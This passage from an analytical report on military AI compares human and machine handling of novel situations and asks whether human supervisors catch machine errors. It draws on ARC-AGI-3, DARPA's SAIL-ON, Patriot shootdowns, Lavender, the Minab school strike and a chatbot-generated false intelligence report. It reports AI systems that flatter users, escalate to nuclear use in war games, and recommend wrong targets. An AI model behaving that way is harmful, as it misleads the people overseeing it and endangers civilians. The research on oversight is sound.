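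The test somewhat favours people, because the researchers began with photographs that people had already posted online as odd, so it could not include anomalies that everyone had overlooked. GPT-4o is also an old model by now. Its particular weakness still matters for weapons, because an operator can ask a machine about an anomaly only after noticing it, and an autonomous weapon may have no operator to ask.

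## Who acts better in a situation never met before

A soldier or a weapon that has noticed something wrong still has to work out how things now behave and choose what to do. Researchers can test this ability with games that have no instructions and that nobody has played before. On the best-known set of these games, people were far better than AI in March 2026 but had lost their lead by September.

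### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of games built by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation that measures progress in AI. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go", so players can rely only on basic notions such as objects, gravity and symmetry. Players score higher if they use fewer moves, so it is better to form a theory and test it than to try every key until something works.

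The leading AI models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model reached 99.9 per cent in September. At its highest effort setting, it needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The human figures came from about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize took the median number of moves among only those who finished each level, which makes the human figures look better. But the median is easier for a model to beat than the original standard, the second-best person on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the old standard rewarded luck.

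Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the scores as of December, shown here with GPT-6 Astra's from September:

| Model | Keeps only the notes it writes | Keeps its reasoning between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The gap between the columns comes mostly from the test's settings, not from the models' intelligence. In the standard test, a model loses its reasoning after every move unless it writes itself a note. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics yet did badly at these games. Once it could keep its reasoning and compress its long history, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had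 got past the first. People don't forget their reasoning between moves, so the right-hand column is the fairer comparison. The left-hand column still matters to anyone building a weapon, because it shows how badly a very capable model can perform with poorly chosen settings.

Smaller systems are catching up too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. It ran for nine hours on a single graphics card without an internet connection. A jammed drone would also have to operate without a connection, but it would have far less time.

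These results call for caution, mainly because the games put no time pressure on the player. An ARC-AGI-3 game waits for the player's next move, and thinking time does not affect the score. The same action always has the same effect in the same position, and some games let the player undo a mistake. ARC Prize itself says that the games do not represent the complexity of the real world.

Part of the human lead in early 2026 may also have come from better visual perception rather than better reasoning. *DiG-bench* (2026) converted five of the games to text, as closely as their spatial puzzles allowed. People had needed fewer steps than the AI model in the original games, but they did not in the text versions.

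People did somewhat better than AI models in *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 20 text games with hidden and sometimes perverse rules. In one game, players are promoted for stealing a colleague's lunch but not for working hard. Between 21 and 30 students played each game, five or ten times each. The peak score of the best student on each game averaged 84.3, compared with 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5. The older Claude Opus 5 scored 81.8 when it ran in software its maker had designed for it.

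That is a narrow lead for a hand-picked group. The top five students on each game averaged a peak of only 75.1, and across all attempts Opus 5.5 outscored the best students, 61.0 to 53.5. After a bad round, the top three students reached a new personal best in the next round 33 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the AI systems. The students varied their approach more, while the AI systems tended to settle on one that only partly worked. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one AI system tried a single combination, failed, and wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have succeeded. But the AI systems were better at long sequences of steps and precise calculation, and some students stopped investigating.

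### Changing the rules halfway

Players of these games know that they are facing something new, but a soldier or a weapon is more likely to meet a familiar task that has changed without warning. The American military research agency DARPA studied this problem from 2019 to 2023 in its SAIL-ON programme. DARPA (2019) wanted systems that could identify something new, adapt to it and then update their model of the world.

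*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. A system performs a familiar task many times, and at some point the testers secretly change the rules. In chess, for example, the rooks and bishops might swap starting places, or a player who captures a piece might lose one too. To make sure the changes came as a surprise, DARPA separated the ten teams that built the systems from the six that tested them.

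The testers measured detection by the share of trials in which the system reported a change after it happened and raised no false alarm before. They measured recovery by comparing the system with an ordinary one that had no means of adapting:

recovery = (new system's performance after the change) / (ordinary system's performance before it)

A score of 1 means that the new system does as well after the change as the ordinary one did when nothing had changed.

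Holder and colleagues found that a system's recovery from a change did not directly depend on accurately detecting it. A program that plays the board game Monopoly shows why. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) described it in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*. Under the normal rules, it won 76 per cent of its games against three simpler programs. When the testers made their hardest changes to the layout of the board, it detected only 32 per cent of them but won 82 per cent of its games. It valued every position afresh from the current rents and locations of the properties, so it could account for many changes without detecting them. When the testers introduced their hardest new kinds of object and action, it detected 48 per cent of them, but its win rate fell to 29 per cent.

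A weapon can cope in the same way. A missile that keeps measuring its distance from a target will correct for an unusual wind without identifying it. But it cannot recognise that the ship it is chasing has surrendered, because its calculations do not account for surrender.

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) compared 47 people with 11 programs in the video game *Angry Birds*, in which players fire birds from a slingshot at pigs. The tests combined eight kinds of change with five physical situations, such as rolling and falling. People noticed nearly every change, usually on the first attempt. In their last two attempts, they passed 92 per cent of tasks when the environment as a whole had changed and 97 per cent when the relations between objects had changed. No program passed more than 3 per cent in either case. But when objects began to interact differently, the best program passed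 75 per cent of tasks and people passed 69 per cent.

People had only four attempts after each change, while the programs had forty. The researchers also told the learning programs when a change had occurred. These advantages make the programs' failures more striking, but the programs are mainly of historical interest because they were far more primitive than the models that now win at ARC-AGI-3.

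SAIL-ON's method has remained more useful than its software. In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, working largely from US Navy laboratories, set out to match SAIL-ON's types of change to military situations so that they could apply its measures there. If a weapon passed secret tests of this kind, its buyers would have much better evidence than if it had passed only its maker's own tests.

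### Problems whose answers can be checked

The strongest evidence that trained systems can do more than repeat their training comes from mathematics. In 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unsolved since 1859. OpenAI's models produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that dates from the 1970s. These proofs could not have been in the training data because they did not yet exist.

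AI has also succeeded in a field closer to war. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two models broke into a simulated company network in every run they completed, with no human help. The institute had hardened the network and planted no way in, so the models had to do original security research. An older model had never succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because nobody was defending the network and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start.

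These results make it hard to argue that machines cannot reason about anything missing from their data. But in mathematics and hacking, unlike in much of combat, the solver can find out whether an answer works before relying on it. A computer can check a proof line by line, and an intruder learns at once whether a password works. The ARC Prize Foundation argued in its account of the games that AI reasoning does well where the model contains enough knowledge of the subject and can get exact feedback.

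Checking makes a great difference even to a mediocre solver. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being right, and attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 500 attempts is right is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 per cent

If a checker can pick out the right answer from 500 attempts, the solver almost always succeeds. Without a checker, there is no way to tell which of the 500 answers to use. With only one attempt, as when a weapon fires at a lorry, the chance of success is 1 per cent. Even afterwards, it may be unclear whether the weapon chose correctly, since a burnt-out lorry does not always show who was inside.

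Some military tasks give quick and reliable feedback. When a radio link is failing, a machine can try many frequencies in a second and detect which ones work. GPT-6 Astra also used few moves in ARC-AGI-3, which shows that it was not merely guessing until something worked. Feedback is scarcest when a weapon has to decide whom it may attack.

Combat also involves an opponent who looks for situations that the other side handles badly. Holder and colleagues mention that this happened to programs that play the board game Go. Around 2022, researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. The search showed that KataGo failed to detect danger when an opponent slowly surrounded a ring of its stones. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, used this trick to win 14 games out of 15, although human players could counter it fairly easily. The researchers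 retrained KataGo to resist the trick, but new attacks still beat it.

The defeat of KataGo by ordinary people is the clearest case of humans outdoing a machine in an unforeseen situation when the machine was otherwise far better than they were. It supports Scharre's worry about shared faults, since every copy of KataGo had the same one. It is weaker evidence of human ingenuity, because a machine had to find the trick first.

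### AI pilots

In August 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight trials, in which eight teams entered AI programs to fly simulated F-16 fighters. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced US Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0. The pilot changed his tactics in the last round and survived longer, but still lost.

The trial's conditions suited the AI. The simulator gave it its opponent's exact position, which a real pilot has to find by looking, and the aircraft had only guns. The AI also favoured head-on attacks, which American pilots do not practise because of the danger of collision. It therefore won partly by putting its human opponent in a situation the pilot had not trained for.

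In December 2022 AI programs moved on to real aircraft and began flying the X-62A, an F-16 modified to be flown by experimental software. In September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an ordinary F-16 over California, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but did not have to take over during the dogfights. The Air Force has not said who won, but it did say that its engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 flights. The system as a whole therefore adapted quickly, but people did much of the adapting between flights.

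Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 and told the Associated Press afterwards that he would trust an AI like the one flying it to decide whether to launch weapons. The flight was poor evidence for that, because it showed that the AI could manoeuvre the aircraft, which Cummings would call a skill. It did not test whether the AI could tell if the other aircraft was an enemy.

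Later tests covered fights at longer range, where pilots rely on sensors rather than sight. In June 2025 an AI program from the German company Helsing flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter against a real Gripen. The program manoeuvred by itself and signalled to the pilot on board when to fire.

A race between small drones better shows what happens when conditions change. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported that their AI pilot, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, using only the drone's own camera and motion sensors. But the researchers noted that people could cope with changes in the light that would confuse Swift. People could also hit something at full speed and keep racing if the drone still flew, whereas nobody had trained Swift to recover from a crash. Engineers could add crashes to the training, but Swift would still be untrained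 for other events they had not foreseen.

### Driverless cars

The largest record of machines acting in open surroundings comes from Waymo, whose driverless cars carry passengers through American cities. Waymo's researchers compared the cars' crashes over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92 per cent fewer that injured a pedestrian. For 127 million miles, up to September 2025, the company reports about 90 per cent fewer serious crashes.

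This result is impressive, and city streets present many unexpected events. Waymo produced the comparison itself, but it used data on crashes that American law requires it to report. The human figures include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a sober and attentive driver would do better than the average. Most driving is also routine, so a machine that never gets tired could have far fewer crashes overall even if it handled strange events worse than people do.

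On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

The engineers had foreseen dead traffic lights. The cars had a rule to treat them as four-way stops, and Waymo said that they had driven through more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it could proceed. The designers had not prepared for so many lights to be out at once, and the requests piled up while the cars waited. A human driver could see from block after block of dark windows that the power cut was widespread. Waymo then set about giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could drive on more decisively.

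Stopping was reasonably safe for the passengers, just as holding fire is usually a reasonably safe default for a weapon. It was less safe for anyone waiting for an ambulance on a blocked street. Because the cars all had the same software, the problem appeared across the city at once, as a correlated failure would across a fleet of drones.

Waymo's cars have also failed in situations that were foreseen. By early December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 times that one of them illegally passed a stopped school bus, including at least five after an update meant to fix the problem.

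### Crises on paper

Some unforeseen situations call for political sense rather than quick reactions. To compare people with language models on this, Max Lamparth and colleagues at Stanford (2024) ran a war game in which 214 national security experts worked in teams on a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The researchers gave the same scenario to language models, which played whole teams.

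The models and the experts broadly agreed on how to respond, but differed on particular actions. The models could be more aggressive, and the outcome depended on the model and the wording of the instructions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. When the models simulated a team discussion, the members agreed far too readily. A team that always agrees is a poor safeguard against a mistaken plan, though the crew of the *Vincennes* also agreed too readily.

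Newer models do not seem to have become more cautious. Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had three of them play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. He had no human players for comparison. A model may also treat a fictional war as a story in which dramatic things should happen, though human experts playing a game know that nobody will die, too.

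Neither study can show who decided better, because nobody knows how the crisis would really have turned out. Both could measure only how far the models and experts differed. The board game Diplomacy has a score, so performance can be compared. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning system, negotiated and played against people in 40 online games. It finished in the top 10 per cent of players who had taken part in more than one game. So a machine can do well at bargaining and alliances when the rules and the goal are fixed, but the outcome of a real crisis may depend on whether a government's goals have changed.

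### Where people still have the advantage

People no longer have a general advantage at working out how something new behaves. The best models now do better than a typical person if the situation does not change while they decide, follows stable rules and gives clear feedback. Machines can also win in fast action governed by familiar physics, such as a dogfight, if conditions stay close to those they practised in.

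People's advantage over machines looks most secure when the explanation lies outside what the sensors show. The driver in San Francisco could connect a dead traffic light with the dark windows around it, and the convoy driver in the empty market can connect the silence with last night's rumours. Nobody has measured how often people make such connections in time, so this judgement rests on individual cases. The advantage also depends on the person being there, and a drone operator who sees only the drone's video has lost much of it.

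People probably also do better when an enemy has designed the surprise to exploit a machine's habits, as in Go. They differ more from one another and are more willing to abandon a method that has stopped working. The results in *Learn2Play Bench* also favour people, but only the best players and by a small margin.

The last kind of novelty is a change in the mission's purpose. Suppose a weapon has orders to destroy a bridge, and refugees begin to cross it to reach the attacker's own lines. Even recognising the refugees perfectly would not be enough to determine whether the commander still wants the bridge destroyed. Goldfarb and Lindsay would call that a matter of judgement. None of these tests measures this kind of judgement, because their designers fixed the goal in advance, even when they hid it from the player.

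## Whether a supervising person catches the machine's error

Even if people are better than machines at spotting oddities or grasping a mission's purpose, a supervisor can prevent a wrong attack only if they see the error in time, find some way to check it, and are willing to overrule a system that is usually right. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, is the best-known person to have done this.

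### Petrov's reasons for doubt

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that received data from satellites monitoring American missile fields. The system reported one missile launch, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm.

He was not sure of this, and later put the odds at about even. His main reason was that he expected an American attack to involve a huge number of missiles, so five made no sense. The satellite system was also new, and he did not fully trust it. Staff who examined the satellite pictures could not see a missile. Ground radar showed nothing either, although real missiles would not have come within its range for some minutes. The cause turned out to be sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

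Petrov doubted the warning mainly because of his general knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably start, which the warning system lacked. People who want humans in charge have this kind of reasoning in mind. But it worked only because the fault produced just a few false launches. If the same sunlight had produced 500, his knowledge of strategy would have led him to believe the warning.

It also mattered who was on duty. Petrov was an engineer who had helped write the system's operating instructions, and he was covering for a colleague that night. He later said that the other officers were career soldiers who had learned to obey orders. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, similarly thinks that another officer might well have trusted the system and reported an attack. That would not necessarily have started a war, since the Soviet leaders might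 have waited for radar confirmation. People remember Petrov because he was right, and one success is little evidence of how often supervisors catch such errors.

### Two aircraft shot down by Patriot

Twenty years later, American Patriot crews did not catch false alarms from their own system. Patriot is an air-defence system whose computer classifies objects by their speed, height and path, and by whether they answer an electronic query. Its operators see the aircraft only as symbols on a screen.

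On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. Its descent matched the criteria that a Patriot battery's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification query, probably because its identification equipment had failed without alerting the airmen. The Patriot crew's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not check their own picture of the air traffic against a wider one. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, and both airmen died.

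The British board of inquiry found faults in both the computer and the crew's training. The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile was too broad, because it covered missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The crew had completed their training, but it had concentrated on recognising threats in general rather than identifying false alarms. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, because the crew were close to its apparent target.

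On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the computer had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. After the loss of the Tornado, the Army had ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until a person intervened. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. The officer had not understood that the order would have this effect.

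In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, summarized its own review. It described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and said that the Army had taught operators to trust the software. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks that Patriot's designers had in mind, but in 2003 the coalition's own aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and dozens of Patriot units might each observe the same aircraft. This created millions of chances for misclassification, so even a very rare error was likely to occur. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

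John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for decades and helped the Army investigate the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he blamed the way the Army had automated one task after another without working out what was left for the operators to do, and had then given them routine drills that did not prepare them to question the computer. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, regardless of who is officially in control. People are also poorly suited to the job, because their attention falls during long watches and the decisive minute comes without warning.

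The data tapes from the *Vincennes* suggest that the crew trusted its computer too little, because the computer had the airliner's altitude right and the crew got it wrong. Kania, however, treats the incident as another case of a crew trusting its computer too much. Telling operators to be more sceptical of machines might have prevented the Patriot shootdowns, but it would not have helped aboard the *Vincennes*, so a supervisor has to know when to trust the machine as well as when to doubt it.

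### Experiments with wrong advice

Psychologists can measure automation bias by giving people an aid that is usually right and then making it fail. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft. All the students had gauges that were always correct, and some also had a computer that alerted them when something needed their attention. When the computer missed an event, students who had it responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the computer gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65 per cent of the time.

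Professional pilots did no better in a similar study published the year before. All of them shut the engine down in response to a false engine-fire warning, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Many later remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there.

The largest study in a military setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a person or an AI system. They varied the difficulty of the task and how reliable they said the adviser was. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Respondents also took more notice of an adviser described as highly competent.

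This suggests that a short introduction to AI might make soldiers worse supervisors than no introduction. However, the study compared people who already had different amounts of knowledge, so it did not test the effect of teaching them. Its participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with no lives at stake.

For *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and his colleagues asked more than 500 people to run a simulated drone mission, after showing them what drone strikes do to civilians to make the stakes feel real. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or allies, then had to say whether one of them had been marked as an enemy or an ally. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds more than half of the time. They were right about 70 per cent of the time before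 hearing from the robot, and about half of the time afterwards.

Random advice is a harsh test, because a real recogniser would be right far more often. Changing your mind can be sensible if your adviser is usually better than you are. This is a problem with weapons, because the supervisor is there to catch the adviser's rare errors.

Recent work with language models has found much the same thing. Defense One (2026) cites research by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the Wharton business school on "cognitive surrender", in which people using AI spend less and less time checking its answers. They gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and let them consult an AI assistant set up to give wrong answers some of the time. Compared with people working alone, participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also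 made people more confident, even when its answers had misled them.

### Skill, hurry and loss of practice

Experience helps, but only up to a point. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with the help of what they thought was an AI system, and made some of its suggestions wrong:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
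|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups seemed almost equally competent until the machine made a mistake. Even the best group caught fewer than half of the errors, although its members checked scans professionally and were not in combat.

A catch rate this low would remove much of the benefit of having a person approve each attack. In the earlier example of an army making 1,000 attacks, machines alone would make 15 wrong attacks on average. A person who judged independently and was wrong only 2 per cent of the time would reduce that to less than one. If people instead caught 46 per cent of the machines' errors, about 8 would remain. In the rare campaign where every machine failed at once, about 540 wrong attacks would get through, compared with 20 if the reviewers were independent. The figure of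 540 is too pessimistic if people learn from the first few disasters, but it shows how much the value of the pause for human approval, which Scharre emphasises, depends on the reviewer's independence.

Time pressure makes independent checking harder. In the Wharton puzzles, people in a hurry did better with an assistant that was right, but still did worse with one that was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback improved their performance, but wrong answers from the assistant still lowered it.

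People also miss more failures when they have other work to do. In a 1993 experiment by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues, students did two other jobs while watching an automatic system for failures. They caught 82 per cent of failures when the system's reliability kept changing, but only 33 per cent when it stayed the same. When watching the system was their only job, they caught nearly all of them. A busy operator is therefore a poor supervisor for a dependable machine, but this arrangement is normal in armies, which automate tasks partly to free people for other work.

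People who stop doing a task may also lose the skill they need to check it. In a 2014 simulator study, 16 airline pilots were only a little rusty at flying by hand, but they had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position or recognising a failed instrument. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of examinations before AI was introduced, but in only 22 per cent of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The decline is consistent with the pilot study, but it does not prove that AI was the cause, because the patients in the two periods may have differed.

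Intelligence analysts face a further difficulty with chatbots, which tend to agree with the user. At Princeton, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. People using an ordinary chatbot grew more confident without getting closer to the answer. Those who received unbiased examples were five times as likely to find the rule. Defense One also reports a concern that AI tools discourage experienced analysts from following the gut feelings that help them spot rare exceptions. If so, armies could lose the ability to spot those exceptions, which is why they keep people involved.

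### Machine leads in Syria and Gaza

Wartime cases are harder to interpret than experiments because armies rarely publish what their machines recommended or how their staff responded. One early case became public only this year. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for recognising objects in images and video, detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat. He told reporters that the three were farm labourers on their way home.

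If Barakat's account is right, the machine correctly detected a vehicle, and a person then wrongly judged it to be hostile. The machine's better detection would have given that person one more chance to make a mistake. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review, so the public does not know what the commander saw or how much time he had.

Israel's Lavender system worked on a much larger scale. In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000. According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war, found the system was right about 90 per cent of the time, and then let staff treat the list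 almost as an order.

One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women fighters. This could catch some errors, such as a phone that had passed from a militant to his wife, but not a man wrongly identified as a militant. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If 10 per cent were wrong, 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake, though the army did not necessarily attack everyone it had marked.

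The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that a system of this kind existed and that people had to approve its targets. The review times, the 90 per cent figure and the number of names come only from the officers. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, thinks the errors contributed to the high number of civilian casualties, but nobody outside the army has the records needed to determine how much.

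Many of the alleged failures also resulted from human policy. The officers said that the number of suspects depended on where the army set the threshold, and that a lower threshold counted police and civil defence workers as suspects. They also said that the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a single junior militant. That permission would have remained even if Lavender had been perfectly accurate and a reviewer had spent an hour on every name.

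### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had struck it with two cruise missiles, killing 157 people, 123 of them children. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by late October.

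The most firmly established cause is out-of-date information. The school building had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and American records still listed it that way. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite pictures, cited by Air Force Times, shows that a wall had separated the building from the compound since some time between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the site had separate entrances by early 2016 and that a play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. The school also had its own website.

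An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system with no connection to the main targeting database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of American reporting on the inquiry. The note made no difference to the strike on the Iranian primary school seven years later, because the information never reached anyone deciding whether to attack.

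Later accounts gave the software a larger role in the mistake than early ones did. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the mistake was probably a common human error and not the result of new technology. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. By September, people involved in the inquiry had told Bloomberg that the Maven Smart System, by then a targeting platform run by Palantir, had included the site among those it recommended for attack on the first day. They also said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had trusted the recommendations too much.

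These staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts that in July three sources had told CNN that the platform did contain alerts about old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency". These accounts are hard to reconcile, and all come from unnamed people who may want to protect themselves or their employers. Either Maven gave no useful warning and staff wrongly assumed the intelligence was sound, or it gave one and staff ignored it. They may also have seen alerts so often that they stopped paying attention. Only the full inquiry could settle what happened.

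Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can compare old and new satellite pictures or search the internet for a school. That is plausible, and the military did have software for comparing pictures. But reviewers normally asked for a comparison only if something already looked wrong to them. They had little reason for suspicion here, because they had an old label and no earlier picture beside the new one. AI or the comparison software might have saved the school, but only if someone had decided to use it.

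Speed probably made matters worse. American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day, and Maven cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. But none of this required anyone to approve the target in a hurry. Reviewers usually look at such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. This one had been on file for years, so there was time to check what the building had become, but nobody did.

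### A Chinese ship and a false report

The error over a Chinese ship was more clearly a machine's, and this time people caught it. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed on CNN that an intelligence report claiming a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme had circulated through the US military in the spring. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft had already taken off when officials cancelled the operation.

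Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, explains how the report came about. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence connected with the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into the standard intelligence report format. Readers saw a familiar document and had no obvious way to tell that its central claim came from a chatbot.

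This whole account comes from four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said the episode "almost started a war", which is an opinion about what China would have done. It is also unclear which chatbot the analyst used, or whether the intelligence was misleading.

People discovered the mistake when they went back to the underlying intelligence. This is good evidence that human review can work if reviewers check the intelligence as well as the report, though in this case it worked very late. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies war games at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to ask where their data came from. AI makes it easier for them to feel confident and harder to see the source. She implies that analysts' habits need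 to improve as much as chatbots' accuracy does.

### Restoring supervision

Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Supporters of human control can reply that most of these failures had ordinary causes. The Patriot crew lacked a radio link, Lavender's reviewers had 20 seconds, and nobody in the Minab case had seen the analyst's note. Armies could give supervisors better displays, better training and more time, and some evidence suggests that this would help.

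People and machines can do better together than people alone when the work is divided well. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, software sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest risk. Compared with the usual method, in which two radiologists read every scan, this found 29 per cent more cancers and reduced reading by 44 per cent, with little change in false alarms. The radiologists had clear pictures and a familiar task, and nobody was trying to deceive them.

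Such success is not typical. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. So as weapons improve, human supervisors will probably overrule more correct decisions for each error they catch. An army might still accept this to avoid killing civilians.

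Displays can encourage people to think for themselves. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) gave 199 people an AI adviser and made some of them commit to an answer, or wait, before they saw its advice. These people followed wrong advice less often than those who received the advice with an explanation, though they liked the system less. Answering first doesn't always help, since participants in the drone experiment did so and still deferred to a robot. Showing reviewers the raw evidence, its date and any disagreement between sources would probably do more than asking them to be sceptical. That information would have exposed the false report about the ship, and an old date displayed beside the school in Minab might have prompted someone to look at a new picture.

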